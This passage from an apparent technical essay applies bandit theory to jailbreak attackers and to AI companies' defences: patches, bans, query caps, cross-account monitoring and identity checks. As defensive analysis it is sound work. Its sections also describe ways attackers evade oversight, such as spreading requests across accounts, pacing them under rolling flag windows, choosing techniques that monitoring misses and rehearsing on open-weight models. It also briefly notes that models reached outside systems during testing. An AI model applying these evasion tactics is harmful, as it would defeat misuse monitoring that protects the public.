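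Slower updates can be enough against ordinary users who copy jailbreaks from one another. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining every week on the detector's own labels cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, with one false alarm per thousand harmless queries, and worked as well as retraining on human labels.

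These jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones by their resemblance to old ones. Self-training fails when an attack is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who tests one technique after another.

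### Patches that leave the same weaknesses

All these gains depend on the change altering which techniques work. If each update breaks only a fraction of the working techniques, the average lifetime of a technique is the number of queries between updates divided by that fraction. With 60,000 queries between releases and a 20% chance that a release breaks any given technique, a technique lasts 300,000 queries on average. Techniques learned on one model often work on another, even one from a different company, so a new version of the same model may well share many of the old one's weaknesses.

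Patches can also work unevenly. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) tested them on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The researchers wrote one patch for each of seven families of attack and then repeated the attacks. The average success rate fell by 36 percentage points, but the rate for two families was still about 33 points higher than for the other five. The average fall overstates the protection, because an attacker who learns will move to whichever family still works best, and because the repeated attacks had not been adapted to the patches.

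Fixing one weakness may create another or make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Ming and colleagues' filter tended to make one kind of mistake on each unfamiliar threat, either missing most of the harmful messages or blocking harmless ones. They train it on harmful and harmless examples together, with extra weight on the kind it gets wrong, so that it does not learn to block a whole topic or style of writing. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed harmful answers from particular models. Developers who patch a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) can use it to test whether the patch stops the harmful behaviour and how it affects the model's responses to similar requests.

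Replacing old weaknesses with new ones barely slows an attacker who needs only one answer. If the company redrew the five working techniques at random before every query, each query would succeed with probability 0.5%, and the attacker would need 200 queries on average. If the same five techniques kept working throughout, the attacker would need 191. Even the fastest possible change adds only nine queries, because this attacker has not yet found a working technique that the change could disable.

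An attacker who picks techniques at random waits longer only if fewer techniques work. Closing one of the five working techniques without opening another raises the average wait from 200 queries to 250, and closing four raises it to 1,000.

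## Defences that remember and react

Companies also act on records of individual accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its systems look for worrying patterns within and across conversations, and trained staff review what is flagged. If someone has broken the rules badly enough, the company may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. One query can then change the result of every later one, an effect that ordinary regret does not account for.

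### Policy regret

Once an attacker's account is blocked, ordinary regret stops growing, because every technique would fail. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner could even achieve low regret this way on purpose, having learned only "how to make its competitors look bad". For example, an attacker who keeps triggering such a block would have almost no regret but would get no harmful answers.

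Policy regret corrects this by replaying the whole attack. Let $x_t(i_1, \dots, i_t)$ be the result of query t when the attacker has used techniques $i_1$ to $i_t$ in that order. Then

$$P_T = \max_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(i, \dots, i) \; - \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(I_1, \dots, I_t)\right].$$

The first term is the score an attacker would get by using technique i on every query, given how the defence would react. The second is the actual attacker's expected score. An oblivious defence does not react to earlier choices, so policy regret equals pseudo-regret.

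The attacker in the first section who lost their account after one query had zero regret over the remaining 999. If another technique would have kept the account open and succeeded 10% of the time, their policy regret is about 100.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that a learner can have low regret by either of the two measures while its regret by the other grows in proportion to T. This matters when both sides are learning.

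### A defence that never forgets

Arora and colleagues give a short proof that for every learner there is an adaptive opponent that forces policy regret proportional to T (their first theorem).

1. Before the first query, the attacker's method gives each technique some probability of coming first. Choose a technique y whose probability p is above zero.
2. Build a defence that lets the first query through and remembers only whether it used y. If it did, every later query fails, whatever the technique. If it did not, every later query succeeds.
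3. With probability p, the attacker opens with y and misses the other T − 1 successes.
4. Someone who used any single technique other than y throughout would have succeeded every time.
5. The policy regret is therefore p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T. The ordinary regret is zero, because at each query all the techniques have the same result.

Learning can't help the attacker here, because the only choice that matters comes before any feedback. The theorem covers every possible method, so against a defence with lasting memory, an attacker has no general guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best single technique.

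Regret depends on p. An attacker who picks their first technique at random from 100 has a p of 1%, so the policy regret over 1,000 queries is only about 10. A small change to the proof makes the regret much larger: the defence serves only accounts that open with the technique the attacker is least likely to try first. With 100 techniques, the probability of opening with that one is at most 1%, so the attacker can expect at most about 11 successes in 1,000 queries, compared with 1,000 for someone who used it throughout.

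### Why the theorem gives defenders limited help

Policy regret measures how far the attacker falls short of what they could have had, so it can be high even when they get many harmful answers. In the original proof, an attacker whose first choice is random still expects about 990 harmful answers from 1,000 queries. If the company in the running example instead closes every account after ten forbidden requests, whatever the technique, the best technique yields one harmful answer on average, so the attacker's policy regret is never more than one. This defence is far better than the one in the proof, although it causes much less policy regret.

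The defence in the proof also depends on knowing how the attacker chooses. Arora and colleagues give a second example, aimed at Exp3, in which the defence copies the attacker's calculations and makes each technique fail with the probability that Exp3 assigns to choosing it. Exp3 moves towards choosing all techniques equally often, and its failures grow in proportion to T. If the attacker used a single technique instead, the copied calculations would assign that technique a lower and lower probability, so the technique would soon almost never fail.

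With 100 techniques, Exp3 fails on at least 1% of queries against this defence, or at least ten in 1,000. With the learning rate used earlier, an attacker who repeated a single technique throughout would fail about once. The Exp3 attacker's policy regret is proportional to T, but they still succeed on up to 99% of queries. A company able to predict an attacker this well would do better to block them.

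A real company also has to tell attackers from ordinary users, whereas the defence in the proof can block anyone without penalty. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These bans cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so the figures do not show how many of the accounts belonged to people trying jailbreaks. They don't give an error rate either, since most banned users did not appeal.

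*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate a defence with a long memory can be. The system stores requests from all users without knowing who sent them, and looks for harmful aims spread over several harmless-looking requests. One text model learns to group requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when their topics differ. A second model, which stays unchanged, keeps the system from treating everyone who asks about a related topic as part of an attack.

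When tested on aims absent from its training data, the system detected more than 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. When simulated attackers adapted to it, 18% of their attacks succeeded. The system's memory does not depend on accounts, so opening a new account does not erase it.

An error rate of 0.2% is low for a single request, but a permanent record accumulates errors. At that rate, if errors were independent, half of honest users would be falsely flagged at least once within about 350 requests. A company could reasonably block one request on such evidence, but not ban someone for life. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly on people with unusual interests, such as chemists and security researchers.

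A defence with lasting memory must also react strongly enough to what it remembers. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) avoids the impossibility result by limiting how much the opponent, here the defence, reacts instead of how long it remembers. The opponent may remember everything, provided its total reaction over T queries stays within the order of √T, which is 1,000 for a million queries. Lowering the attacker's success rate by a tenth of a percentage point throughout would prevent about 1,000 successes. If the attacker had a technique that worked 10% of the time, blocking the account halfway through would prevent 50,000.

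### Cool-downs and learning in batches

Many defences react only to recent behaviour. For example, a company might treat an account more strictly for a while after a suspicious request and then return to normal. A defence is memory-bounded if the result of a query depends only on the current technique and the attacker's previous m choices. An attacker who stays with one technique for long enough will learn how such a defence responds to constant use of that technique. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes the same point about games, where the opponent's response settles once the learner has repeated one policy often enough.

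Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method.

1. Divide the T queries into batches of τ queries each, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each batch, let an ordinary bandit method such as Exp3 choose a technique, and use it for the whole batch.
3. At the end of the batch, give the method the average result, as if the whole batch had been a single query.

If R(J) is a bound on the method's ordinary regret over J rounds against adaptive opponents, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

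$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The method makes T/τ decisions, each affecting τ queries, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for up to m queries at the start of each batch, when the defence may still be reacting to the previous technique. The last term covers any queries left over at the end. Longer batches reduce the second term but increase the first, because the attacker makes fewer decisions and learns more slowly.

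For Exp3, the best choice of τ gives a bound of

$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

plus smaller terms. Policy regret per query therefore shrinks towards zero, which is impossible to guarantee against unlimited memory. The attacker doesn't need to know m to use the method. If they do know it, they can ignore the first m results in each batch and choose a better τ, and the bound then grows only with the cube root of m.

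*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) compares how fast policy regret must grow with the number of queries, $T$, against different opponents. It grows as $\sqrt{T}$ when the opponent is oblivious, as $T^{2/3}$ when its memory is bounded, and as $T$ when its memory is unlimited. For a million queries, these rates give 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000, leaving aside constants, logarithms and the number of techniques. If the opponent has a memory of two rounds, the $T^{2/3}$ rate holds even for a learner with full information, because seeing what every technique would do now does not show how the defence would have reacted to different earlier queries.

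Like the earlier guarantees, this bound is too loose to predict much. Suppose an attacker in the running example faces a cool-down of ten queries and knows its length. Even with the better choice of τ, the bound guarantees them some successes only after about 62 million queries, compared with about 92,000 against an oblivious defence.

A calculation shows the difference between short and lasting memory more clearly. Suppose that whenever the attacker tries one of the 95 useless techniques, the company's monitoring recognises it and blocks the account's next m queries. The five good techniques never set off the monitoring, even when they fail. The attacker sees only that a query failed, so they try each technique several times in a row and stay with the first one that works.

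| How long the account stays blocked | Average queries to first success | Average harmful answers in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 191 | about 980 |
| 10 queries | about 510 | about 950 |
| 100 queries | about 2,250 | about 775 |
| Permanently | 95% of attackers never succeed | 50 |

With the ten-query cool-down, the attacker does best by using each technique about 21 times before moving on. If the previous technique set off the monitoring, the first ten queries are wasted, but the other 11 still test the new technique. The cool-down nearly triples the wait for the first success, but it reduces the number of answers an attacker gets over many queries by only about 3%. With a permanent record, the attacker has one chance to choose a good technique, unless they can open another account.

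### When using one technique is a poor benchmark

Policy regret still compares the attacker with someone who never changes technique, and some defences penalise repetition. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) gives an example with two options that fail when repeated. Suppose a company blocks any technique that the account used in its previous query, and an attacker has two techniques that otherwise always work. If they stay with one, they succeed on the first query and fail on the other T − 1, but their policy regret is zero because using only the other technique would have done no better. If they alternate, every query succeeds.

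Malik and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best sequence of choices, and call the difference complete policy regret. They study opponents that respond only to how often the learner has used an option in the last m rounds. The lower bound on this regret is of order $\sqrt{mKT}$, and their method achieves $mK\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. For 100 techniques, a memory of ten and a million queries, these formulas give about 32,000 and 1,000,000. The second figure equals the number of queries, so the attacker still has no useful guarantee.

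If the order of the choices matters too, learning can take far longer. In another of their examples, the opponent gives way only after one particular sequence, like a combination lock. Even with only two options, finding the sequence takes on the order of $2^m$ rounds, or about a million when m is 20. So even an opponent with a short memory can make the best sequence very hard to find, although the attacker can easily compete with the best single technique.

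### Making it expensive to change technique

A cool-down penalises the attacker for trying a bad technique. A company could instead penalise every change of technique, for example by imposing a delay or an extra check when the style of an account's requests changes abruptly. In bandit theory this penalty is a switching cost. The learner loses an amount c whenever their choice differs from the previous one, and regret includes these losses. If c = 1, the attacker loses as much from each change as from missing one harmful answer. The defence needs to remember only the previous technique.

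Switching costs hurt an attacker most when comparing techniques requires many switches. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain this with two options whose results drift up and down together, with one always slightly better. An attacker who stays with one technique sees that technique's success rate drift but can't tell whether the other would be doing better. The attacker learns about the difference only by switching, because the change in results then includes the gap between the two techniques.

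If the gap is one percentage point and the attacker has a million queries, detecting it takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ switches. When c = 1, the attacker loses 10,000 harmful answers by making them. An attacker who doesn't know which technique is better may lose one percentage point on each of the million queries, which is also on the order of 10,000 harmful answers. A larger gap would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would reduce the loss per query. In general, for $T$ queries, the worst gap is about $T^{-1/3}$ and the loss is about $T^{2/3}$.

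The first version of this proof let the results drift without limit, but a success rate has to stay between 0% and 100%. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, solved the problem with a different kind of random walk, in which the level at each query equals the level at some earlier query plus a small random step. The earlier query's number is found by writing the current query's number in binary and changing its last 1 to a 0, so query 180, for example, builds on query 176. Over a million queries, every level is the sum of at most 20 steps, so it rarely drifts too far. Each switch also reveals only a limited amount about the gap, because it separates at most 20 queries from the earlier ones they build on.

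This gives a lower bound of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}/\log T$ for c = 1. It also holds when every result is either a success or a failure, as it is for jailbreak attempts here. The same bound applies to memory-bounded opponents in general, so no method can improve much on the $T^{2/3}$ rate of batching.

Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, determined the exact growth rate for c = 1 and an otherwise oblivious opponent. Apart from a constant factor, and up to a maximum of T, it is

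$$\frac{K^{1/3}T^{2/3}}{\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)}.$$

Plain batching lacks the logarithm in the denominator, so it is slightly worse than necessary. Gan's method switches at random moments within each batch and compares average results over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more queries on either side of the switch. Results close to the switch count most, because the shared drift has had little time to change them. The method also occasionally uses another option briefly, which cancels the errors from using the same option for many rounds in a row.

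For 100 techniques and a million queries, Gan's formula gives about 10,600, while the rate without switching costs, $\sqrt{KT}$, gives 10,000. Counting each change as one harmful answer therefore makes little difference to the growth rate over a million queries. Gan's formula gives only 1.7 times the rate without switching costs at 100 million queries, and 3.1 times at ten billion.

These numbers leave out the constants, which could easily outweigh a difference of 6%. Gan proves that the true value lies between 1/200 and 310 times the formula's value. Here the lower limit is 53 missed successes, and the upper limit exceeds the total number of queries. The comparison shows how slowly the effect of a unit cost grows, but not how many successes a particular attacker would lose.

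Higher switching costs help the defence, but the attacker's loss grows only with the cube root of the cost. Detecting a gap of ε takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches at a cost of c each, while an attacker who ignores the gap loses about εT. The two are equal when ε is $(c/T)^{1/3}$, which makes the loss about $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Dekel and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $c^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, as long as T is larger than cK (for six or more techniques). The company therefore has to raise the switching cost eightfold to double the attacker's loss, and 1,000-fold to increase it tenfold.

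In the running example, an attacker with a good technique gets one harmful answer every ten queries. If the company makes the attacker wait after each change for the time it takes to send 80 queries, c is 8. A c of 1,000 requires a delay of 10,000 queries, which few honest users would tolerate if they sometimes triggered it by accident.

Attackers who don't adjust to the penalty for switching techniques lose more. Dekel and colleagues prove that for any method with regret of order √T, such as plain Exp3, some sequences of results make it switch on a constant share of queries, up to logarithmic factors. At the start of an attack with 100 equally weighted techniques, Exp3 changes technique 99% of the time, and batching avoids most of these changes.

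The slowdown from √T to $T^{2/3}$ occurs only if success rates drift. If they stay constant, the attacker can test each technique in a few long runs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe a method that keeps regret close to √T while the number of switches per technique grows only as log log T. For a million queries, it works in five stages and tests each remaining technique in one run per stage, so 100 techniques need at most 500 switches. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise finds that, with constant success rates, switching costs do not affect the long-run lower bound.

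An attacker who wants one answer can also change techniques less often. In the running example, cycling through the list takes 191 queries on average and almost as many changes of technique. Trying each technique 29 times before moving on takes about 490 queries but only about 17 changes. The second approach is faster if each change takes at least as long as two queries.

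## Query limits, bans and multiple accounts

A company can also cap the number of queries an account may send per day, or ban the account permanently after a certain total. A daily cap delays an attacker, while a ban can stop them from ever succeeding, unless they can open more accounts.

### Daily limits and lifetime budgets

Suppose the company in the running example allows each account 20 queries a day. An attacker who picks techniques at random then needs 200 queries, or ten days, on average to get a first success. About 95% of such attackers succeed within 30 days, and nearly all succeed eventually.

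If the company instead bans the account after 20 queries, the chance of a success before the ban is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%.$$

More than nine in ten attackers with a single account therefore fail. But an attacker with ten accounts has 200 queries, which raises their chance of success to 63%.

A daily limit can still be useful because it gives the company time to patch. In the earlier example of techniques that expire, patching each technique after about 180 uses halved the attacker's success rate. With a limit of 20 uses a day, an attacker with one account takes nine days to reach 180 uses, so the company has nine days to patch. An attacker with ten accounts gets there in under 22 hours, close to the 16 to 24 hours that Sangfor's system needs for a patch.

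Few customers would accept a limit of 20 messages, so the company has to count only forbidden requests, which requires recognising them. The next few calculations assume that it recognises every one.

### What an account has to cost

Let B be the number of queries an account can send before the ban, c the cost of opening an account, and v the value of one harmful answer to the attacker. If each query succeeds with probability p, an account succeeds with probability $P = 1 - (1-p)^B$, and the attacker needs 1/P accounts on average. The attack costs more than it is worth if

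$$\frac{c}{P} > v.$$

The table applies this to the running example with accounts that cost $10 each, which is an invented price.

| Forbidden requests before the ban | Chance of success per account | Accounts needed on average | Average cost of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 | $2,000 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 10.5 | $105 |
| 100 | 39% | 2.5 | $25 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1 | $10 |

A company that bans every account at its first forbidden request still can't raise the attacker's expected cost above c/p, which is $2,000 here. To deter someone who would pay $10,000 for the answer, it has to make accounts more expensive or improve its safeguards. Each new account has the same chance of success as the last, so an attacker who thought the first one was worth buying has no reason to stop after losing it.

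A fraud ring that wants many answers pays for the search only once. After it finds a good technique, it gets an average of two harmful answers from each 20-query account, at $5 per answer.

Accounts may cost an attacker very little. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some attackers use login details stolen from business customers. A stolen account also has a history of normal use, which makes the theft harder to notice.

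Query budgets work much better against attacks that need many queries. If accounts were banned after 20 queries, AISI's automated search, which used about 660,000 queries, would have needed 33,000 accounts. At $10 each, the accounts would have cost $330,000, a thousand times as much as the queries.

*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) builds a similar comparison into a full argument that a model is safe to release. Its hypothetical developer has a red team attack the safeguards, estimates the effort needed to get past them, and puts that estimate into a quantitative model of the risk. For the worst harms, the value of a successful attack is hard to express in money, and a state-backed group may be willing to pay for thousands of accounts.

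### Bandits with a limited budget

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013) gives a general model of a learner with limited resources. Each choice brings a reward and uses up some amount of each resource, and the game ends as soon as any resource runs out. The name comes from the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. For an attacker, the resources could be queries, money and the number of times monitoring can flag an account before the company closes it.

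When more than one resource is limited, the best single technique may no longer be the best plan. Suppose an account can send 1,000 queries and survive 20 flags. A bold technique succeeds on 10% of queries and draws a flag on 5%. A cautious one succeeds on 4% and draws a flag on 1%.

| Plan | Queries sent | Flags | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold technique only | 400 | 20 | 40 |
| Cautious technique only | 1,000 | 10 | 40 |
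| 250 bold queries, 750 cautious | 1,000 | 20 | 55 |

On average, the bold technique runs out of flags with 600 queries unused, the cautious one runs out of queries with ten flags left, and the mixture uses up both its queries and its flags.

Tran-Thanh, Chapman and colleagues (2012), in *Knapsack based Optimal Policies for Budget-Limited Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the same point about a single budget when options use different amounts of it, since an option that uses little can use up what remains after one that uses more. They give two methods whose regret grows only logarithmically, and prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

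Logarithmic growth favours attackers who pool their accounts. If 100 accounts share their findings, the group has one large query budget and only has to learn once which techniques work, whereas 100 attackers working alone must each learn it separately. The guarantee is of little use to a lone attacker whose account allows 20 queries, because that isn't enough to try each of 100 techniques even once.

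*Bandits with Knapsacks* also includes a "null arm", which earns nothing and uses up only time. An attacker who chooses it sends no query. Waiting achieves nothing under a lifetime budget, but it is a good way to keep an account open when old flags expire.

### Bandits that end in ruin

A ban is often a matter of chance, because monitoring catches some forbidden requests and misses others. Bandit theory has a version for this too, in which a learner who suffers too many losses is ruined and can't continue. Suppose the company closes an account the first time it catches a forbidden request, and each query has a probability h of ending that way. The account then faces a race between a success and a ban. If the two never happen on the same query, the success comes first with probability

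$$\frac{p}{p+h}.$$

With h at 5%, an account that never succeeded would last 20 queries on average. An attacker who picks techniques at random succeeds before the ban 9.1% of the time and needs 11 accounts on average, so the unpredictable ban works about as well as a fixed limit of 20 queries.

The risk of a ban changes which technique is best for an attacker who wants many answers. If 5% of queries using the bold technique above led to a ban, it would produce an average of two harmful answers before the account closed. The cautious technique succeeds less than half as often, but if only 1% of its queries led to a ban, it would produce an average of four. Attackers who adapt to bans therefore have a reason to prefer techniques that monitoring tends to miss.

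No learning method can remove the risk of ruin for an attacker with one account, who may be banned before learning anything. The number of successes they miss after a ban grows in proportion to T, as it does against a defence with lasting memory. Bans are a much smaller problem for an attacker who can buy another account, because each ban costs them only c and they keep everything they learned before it.

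### How little a group needs to share

Sharing results makes hardly any difference before the first success. Ten accounts with 20 queries each can try every technique in the running example twice. If the attacker divides the list among the accounts in advance, the group has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 63% if each account chooses techniques at random. Neither plan requires communication during the attack. If every account starts at the top of the same published list, the group tests the same 20 techniques ten times each, and its chance falls to 51%.

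Sharing becomes valuable once something works. The next table gives the average number of 20-query accounts a group needs to obtain ten harmful answers.

| How the accounts cooperate | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| Not at all, though each account keeps using a technique that has worked | nearly 60 |
| Ten accounts at a time, pooling results only after all ten are banned | about 20 |
| Each account sees every earlier result | about 15 |

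In the second row, the group usually has to pool its results only once or twice before the remaining accounts can all use the same good technique at the same time.

Bandit theorists call this a batched bandit, because the learner sees results only at the end of each batch of queries. A short calculation shows how few batches a group needs when success rates stay constant. Testing techniques over b queries reveals gaps in their success rates larger than about $1/\sqrt{b}$, leaving aside constants and the number of techniques. With two batches, the group may miss up to b successes in the first, when it knows nothing. In the second it may be using a technique that is worse by $1/\sqrt{b}$, which costs up to $T/\sqrt{b}$. These two losses are equal when b is $T^{2/3}$, and so the total loss is of the same order. Applying the same reasoning to M batches gives a loss of order

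$$T^{1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}.$$

| Batches | Missed successes in a million queries, by order of magnitude formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | 1,000 |

A group that pools its findings only four times over a million queries therefore loses only about a quarter more than one that shares every result immediately. To hinder attackers by disrupting their communication, a company would have to disrupt nearly all of it. Changing the defence often is more promising, because results from one batch may be out of date by the next.

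### Detection across queries

So far we have assumed that the company recognises every forbidden request. Real monitoring misses some and flags some harmless conversations by mistake. When misuse is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged conversations are harmless.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and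 94% figures count only misuse that the classifier flags, so they don't measure how much both methods miss.

If the same rates applied to real misuse, a user with 1,000 harmless conversations would receive about ten flags. If one conversation in 100,000 were malicious, the system would catch it 78% of the time and raise about 1,000 false flags on the other 99,999, so only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct.

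A company can reduce false alarms by looking for accounts with several flags. Suppose 100,000 accounts each hold 20 conversations a day. One belongs to an attacker, and all of its conversations are malicious. Another 100 belong to security researchers and biologists whose legitimate work sets off the monitoring 30% of the time, a figure invented for this example. The remaining accounts have the usual 1% false alarm rate, and errors are independent.

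| Flags in a day before a review | Researchers reviewed, out of 100 | Other honest users reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 18,200 |
| 3 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 76 | about one a week |
| 10 | 5 | practically none |

The attacker almost always exceeds even the highest threshold. Raising the threshold from one to five spares nearly all ordinary users but leaves about 76 researchers under review for every attacker. Raising it to ten also spares most researchers, but the attacker can then send about 13 forbidden requests before a review, compared with six or seven at a threshold of five.

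A second check can also reduce false flags. If a more careful reviewer keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, the share that are correct rises from one in 1,300 to about one in 15. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of 481 million internal transcripts for cases in which the company's models had got into outside computer systems during testing. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. It was looking for misbehaving models, not malicious users, but the figures give a sense of how much harmless material a first stage may pass on.

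Even when a scan flags few chats, every flag can be a false positive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had a model search those chats for dangerous biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

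### Linking accounts

An attacker can stay under a threshold by spreading requests across accounts. If twenty accounts send one forbidden request each, the average is 0.78 flags per account, which looks much like the record of an unlucky honest user. If the company can tell that the accounts belong together, it sees about 16 flags in total.

Linking also makes it harder to replace a banned account. Suppose the company recognises a share λ of an attacker's new accounts and closes them before the attacker can use them. The average cost of one harmful answer becomes

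$$\frac{c}{(1-\lambda)P}.$$

If the company recognises 90% of the new accounts, the attacker in the running example needs 105 accounts instead of 10.5. Recognising half only doubles the number to 21, so linking accounts has to be quite accurate before it makes a large difference.

Grouping accounts has its own base-rate problem. A firm whose staff hold 2,000 harmless conversations a day would receive about 20 false flags, more than the attacker above. The threshold for a group therefore has to rise with its traffic, which makes an attacker inside a large organisation harder to detect.

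Anthropic groups flags by organisation every night, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Its safety team then reviews accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. The system attributed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to one customer, and Anthropic reported the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The same assessments only cut attackers' success rate from 79% to 54% when used as a live filter, because attackers can reword blocked requests and try again.

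Companies already look for patterns across conversations. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, a tool that summarises features of each conversation and can reveal groups of malicious users the company did not know about. An attacker banned by one company can move to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

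### Monitoring without keeping the data

Detecting attacks that span several queries requires a record of earlier queries, but many businesses, such as banks and hospitals, don't want an AI company to keep their data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company discards each request after processing it, so its safeguards check each request separately.

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days so that it could compare activity across time and accounts. After many customers objected, the company developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it went into public beta in November 2026. Customers keep the conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search these conversations for patterns of misuse and send the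 customer's security team alerts that contain no prompts or replies. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

This arrangement suits cases where the attacker is an employee or a thief with stolen login details. It would help less if the customer's own management were behind the misuse, because the alerts go to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which responds to attackers who probe safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. In this system, OpenAI also receives a signal identifying the type of activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can see the full alert and may share the content to appeal.

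Anthropic's monitoring covers a rolling window of recent traffic, so old requests eventually fall outside it. This turns a lifetime budget back into a limit per unit of time. Suppose a company bans any account that collects five flags within 30 days. An attacker who sends four forbidden requests every 30 days can never reach five flags. At that pace, the 200 queries needed on average for a first success take about four years with one account, but only a month with 50 accounts if the company doesn't link them.

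No single layer of defence has to catch every attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists both monitoring and safeguards that block requests among the company's protections. The year before, Anthropic combined real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and access controls in a safeguards plan. Real-time filters lower p, while monitoring lowers the number of queries B that an account can send, and the attacker's effort depends on both.

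### Identity checks and legitimate researchers

A company can make accounts more expensive by checking identity before it allows sensitive uses. An honest researcher passes the check once, but an attacker needs another person's documents or cooperation after each ban. If each usable identity costs $500 instead of $10, the average cost of a harmful answer in the running example rises from $105 to about $5,200. Checks also make it easier to recognise a banned user who returns.

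The benefit shrinks if verified users face weaker safeguards, because a verified account is then more useful to an attacker. The contractor chats are an extreme case. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have given them access without the filters.

Security researchers and attackers often ask the same questions, since both need to know how a weakness works. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that safeguards on Claude Fable 5 redirected some cybersecurity and biology research requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A separate safeguard, aimed at people building competing models, made answers worse without notifying anyone. After complaints, Anthropic promised to make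 that safeguard visible too, and said this would increase false positives.

A narrower exemption can reduce the burden. 凤凰网 reports that an administrator can add a note to the self-assessment instruction saying that a session is authorised research on a particular open-source system. Claude then stops flagging work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else. A researcher with permission to test one program can work normally, and a thief who takes over the account gains little outside that program. Independent researchers with no organisation to vouch for them would still face the ordinary limits.

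### Rehearsal on open-weight models

Attackers face no query limit on models they run on their own computers, and Shukla and colleagues found that what attackers learn from these models often works on others.

If practice raises an attacker's success rate per query from 0.5% to 5%, as in the earlier example, the attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding within one 20-query account, about the same as with ten accounts and no practice. The average cost of a harmful answer falls from $105 to about $16. An attacker who already knows one good technique has an 88% chance of succeeding within one account.

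Stricter bans still raise the cost for an attacker who has rehearsed, but by less. If a company closes every account at its first forbidden request, this attacker has to buy 20 accounts on average instead of 200. Rehearsal helps less against filters that only the company runs, because the attacker can test them only by sending queries the company can count.

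## Hiding, delaying or falsifying the attacker's feedback

Query limits reduce the number of replies an attacker gets. A company can also make each reply less useful by showing less, answering later or sending a fake answer that looks like a successful jailbreak.

An attacker learns that a jailbreak technique worked by receiving the harmful answer, so the reward and the feedback arrive together. A company therefore can't hide a success without blocking it, but it can delay every reply and hide or falsify the signs that an attempt has failed.

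### Information per query

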